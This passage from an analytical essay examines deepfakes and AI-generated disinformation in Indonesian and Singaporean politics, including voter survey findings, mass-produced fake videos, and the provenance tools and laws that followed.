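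Loose use of the word "deepfake" also makes surveys harder to interpret. NTU's *The ubiquity of deepfake technology* reports a survey of 1,231 people in which 54 per cent had heard of deepfakes, and a third of those said they had shared something they later learnt was a deepfake. Some of them may have shared ordinary edits rather than deepfakes.

The December article is Yang Hui's last known comment of her own on AI. She has apparently published nothing on the image, voice and video generators that became widely available afterwards.

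### Indonesia's 2024 election

Deepfakes became widespread in Indonesian politics during the next election campaign. In October 2023 a video of Widodo speaking fluent Mandarin went viral. The communications ministry said that AI had produced it, and found similarities with a video already on YouTube, according to Tempo's *Kominfo Ministry Asserts Jokowi's Speech in Chinese Produced by Deepfake* (2023). Its maker had probably put a new voice on real footage, which makes it hard to class as either a deepfake or a simple edit. In a talk summarised in RSIS's *DRUMS 2025* (2026), the report of a CENS conference, the media anthropologist Sahana Udupa used the term "thick fakes" for such mixtures, which may combine AI, crude cutting and real phone recordings.

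The following January a senior politician in the Golkar party shared a deepfake of former president Suharto. The video drew 4.2 million views in five days, according to Baharudin's *Spread of deepfakes in Indonesia highlights need for effective regulation* (2024). But Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that only 14.5 per cent of voters surveyed about the video thought the speech was authentic. Suharto had been dead for 16 years, and Golkar probably wanted to attract attention more than to convince people that the video was real.

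The same survey tested two fakes that were easier to believe. *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) describes face-to-face interviews with 2,020 voters in November 2023 and again in early February 2024, with 1,919 taking part both times. In the second round, interviewers showed everyone two deepfakes. In the first, the party leader Surya Paloh appeared to scold the presidential candidate Anies Baswedan. About 23 per cent had come across it before, and 18 per cent believed the conversation took place. The second showed Prabowo Subianto, who went on to win, giving a speech in Arabic, an attractive skill in a Muslim leader. Only 19 per cent had seen it before, but 28 per cent believed it.

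Muhtadi and Wihardja describe this as low exposure and low impact, but 19 per cent of an electorate of about 204 million is some 38 million people. The belief figures are also hard to apply to the campaign, because an interviewer who asks whether a speech really happened encourages people to doubt it, whereas a friend's WhatsApp message would not.

Party loyalty affected which fakes people believed. The more inclined people had been in November to vote for Anies, the less likely they were to believe the recording that embarrassed him. Because the researchers measured loyalty first, the recording cannot have caused it. The pattern was weaker for Prabowo's speech. Supporters of his two rivals were somewhat less likely to believe it, but the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and his own supporters were no more likely to believe it than anyone else. People with internet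 access were more likely to have seen the fakes but no more likely to believe them.

Partisan belief was even more evident for stories that did not involve AI. For instance, 48 per cent had heard that nepotism influenced the court ruling that let Widodo's son run for vice-president, and 31 per cent believed it. This supports Yang Hui's view that older methods could have as much effect as deepfakes, though the comparison is rough because the nepotism story was a serious allegation about a real ruling and naturally reached more people than a fake speech.

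Prabowo's team used AI to portray him, a former general accused of human rights abuses, as a chubby-cheeked cartoon. These may have been the campaign's most successful AI images without deceiving anyone, though Fulcrum notes that the effect of such images is difficult to judge. They fit Yang Hui's argument about the emotional power of pictures, but her remedies, such as provenance records and forensic tests, would not work against them because nobody mistakes the cartoon for a photograph.

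A harder case for her came in August 2025, when a fake video of the finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, circulated shortly before rioters looted the minister's home. Modern Diplomacy's *Deepfakes and the Fragility of Democracy* (2025) treats the episode as an example of how quickly order can break down. But the unrest had other causes, including anger at lawmakers' allowances, and rioters attacked other politicians' homes too. As with Ahok, it is easier to show that the video came before the looting than that it caused it.

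Fraud is a clearer exception. Criminals have used deepfakes of Prabowo to swindle Indonesians, and Aribowo Sasmito of Mafindo told AFP (2025) that his team was finding new deepfake scams every week. He said the scams arrived in 2024 because the tools had become cheaper and more accessible.

### Warnings and cheap videos in Singapore

By 2024 Benjamin Ang, the head of Yang Hui's old research centre, CENS, sounded much more worried about deepfakes than she had. He and Muhammad Faizal, who worked in another part of RSIS, wrote *Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence* (2024) after deepfakes of Singapore's former prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, had moved from promoting cryptocurrency to commenting on foreign relations. They feared that such deepfakes might mislead foreigners who did not know Lee well. They also cited a fake video of Ukraine's president telling his soldiers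 to surrender, which hackers had placed on a news website, and fake audio of the Philippine president telling his forces to respond to Chinese attacks.

Yang Hui was concerned with what most disinformation would look like, while Ang and Faizal asked how much harm a single fake could do at a dangerous moment. A deepfake has an advantage for causing such harm, because its maker doesn't need to find a recording in which a president comes close to ordering an attack. Still, Ang and Faizal's cases are mostly attempts. Ukrainians debunked the surrender video, and the Philippine audio "could have" raised tensions.

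Clint Watts of Microsoft gave some support to both sides at the CENS conference in October 2025. He said that AI was hard to use convincingly and that people tended not to fall for imitations of someone familiar. But he also said that they were more likely to believe a fake they came across in private, and that misleading information could be widespread during a disaster.

Singapore's election of May 2025 passed without a major deepfake scandal. The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025) cited a count of 11 potentially problematic videos. The most widely circulated, with over 70,000 plays, was an AI-generated portrait of Prime Minister Lawrence Wong with a voiceover in Thai. In a survey that the communications scholar Carol Soon presented at the same CENS conference, one in three respondents said they regularly encountered AI-manipulated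 content. She suggested three possible reasons the figure was not higher: restraint, regulation, or fakes so realistic that voters did not notice them. If the last reason is right, the survey undercounts the most realistic fakes.

Much larger campaigns followed. The South China Morning Post reported that the broadcaster CNA had analysed nearly 300 Chinese-language AI videos about Singapore on YouTube and found that seven in ten attacked Wong. In July 2026 CNA published two more investigations. The first, *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026), found about 500 videos that made false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia and had more than 3 million views in total. They came from a network of at least 30 accounts that reused voices and scripts, according to Thairath Online's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake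 News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026). The second, *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026), found that videos imitating the founder of Alibaba had more than a million views.

Those totals average roughly 6,000 views per TikTok video and 4,000 per Jack Ma video, but they don't measure persuasion. A platform may count a view after a few seconds, and one person may watch many of the videos. Experts suggested that bots could account for some of the traffic to the earlier YouTube videos. Real viewers may live outside Singapore, already agree with the message, or not believe it. The computer scientist Anthony Tung said that some viewers half-suspect a video is fake and keep watching, according to a summary of his comments in NUS Computing's notice of the Jack Ma investigation. He added that "detection does not equal rejection", so a viewer who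 spots the fake may still absorb the message. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to compare the opinions of people who saw the videos with those of similar people who did not, ideally by deciding at random who watched.

Yang Hui argued that deepfakes were peripheral because simpler tools were easier to deploy, but the videos show that this is no longer generally true. A commentary from RSIS (2026) reports that producers can automate the script, voiceover and editing of a 20-minute video for as little as US$1 to US$2. Tung pointed out in a radio interview, summarised in NUS Computing's *Jack Ma spreading misinformation, or is he*, that the tools now run on an ordinary desktop computer, where platforms' safeguards don't apply. Simple edits are still cheap, but they can't supply hundreds of new videos a month.

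Udupa argued that the effect of deepfakes on elections is questionable, and that how extreme content spreads matters more than the sophistication of the AI behind it. She described party workers who join trusted WhatsApp groups, where members feel obliged to agree with a message, especially one from a senior relative. Yang Hui had written something very similar about WhatsApp in 2019.

### Provenance tools and deepfake laws

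Singapore has since adopted versions of several measures that Yang Hui proposed, though there is no evidence that her articles influenced these decisions. In May 2024 the government launched the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS) with S$50 million in funding. Its detection tool, Sleuth, looks for anomalies in pixels. Staff in some public agencies and media companies already use it, according to Marketing-Interactive's *SG develops new tool to verify digital content and tackle deepfakes*. CATOS has also worked with Adobe on provenance and planned to release a free tool called Provo in 2026. Publishers can use Provo to label an image or video with its source, date and edits, and readers can see the label through a browser extension.

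This is much weaker than the legal duty on device makers that she had in mind, because publishers choose whether to use Provo and readers have to install the extension. The label disappears if someone alters the file without authority, but a missing label proves little as long as most genuine videos have none.

The law has gone further. During the election period, a 2024 amendment to Singapore's election rules bans realistic manipulated content that shows candidates saying or doing things they did not. The ban covers splicing and dubbing as well as AI, so it would catch some of the simple edits that worried Yang Hui. Since 29 June 2026, victims of deepfakes have also been able to report them directly to a new Online Safety Commission (Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, 2026). This helps with personal abuse, which her articles largely did not cover.

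The 2019 falsehoods law covers deepfakes that make false statements of fact, but it seems poorly suited to mass-produced ones, because correcting them one at a time would take far longer than making more. In March 2026 a member of parliament asked why ministers had issued no correction order over an AI video claiming that Wong's resignation was certain. In its reply, the digital ministry (MDDI, 2026) described accounts that had published many such videos.

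Indonesia has moved more slowly. Its communications ministry responded to the election deepfakes with a circular letter on AI ethics, according to Yuniar A. in *Indonesian government encourages ethical AI to tackle deepfakes*. VietnamPlus reported in *Indonesia to crack down on deepfake content* that the ministry was later drafting more specific rules, and that a deputy minister had asked large technology companies for free tools to identify AI-generated content. Such tools would not have caught the clips of Ahok or Rizieq, which contained no AI-generated content.
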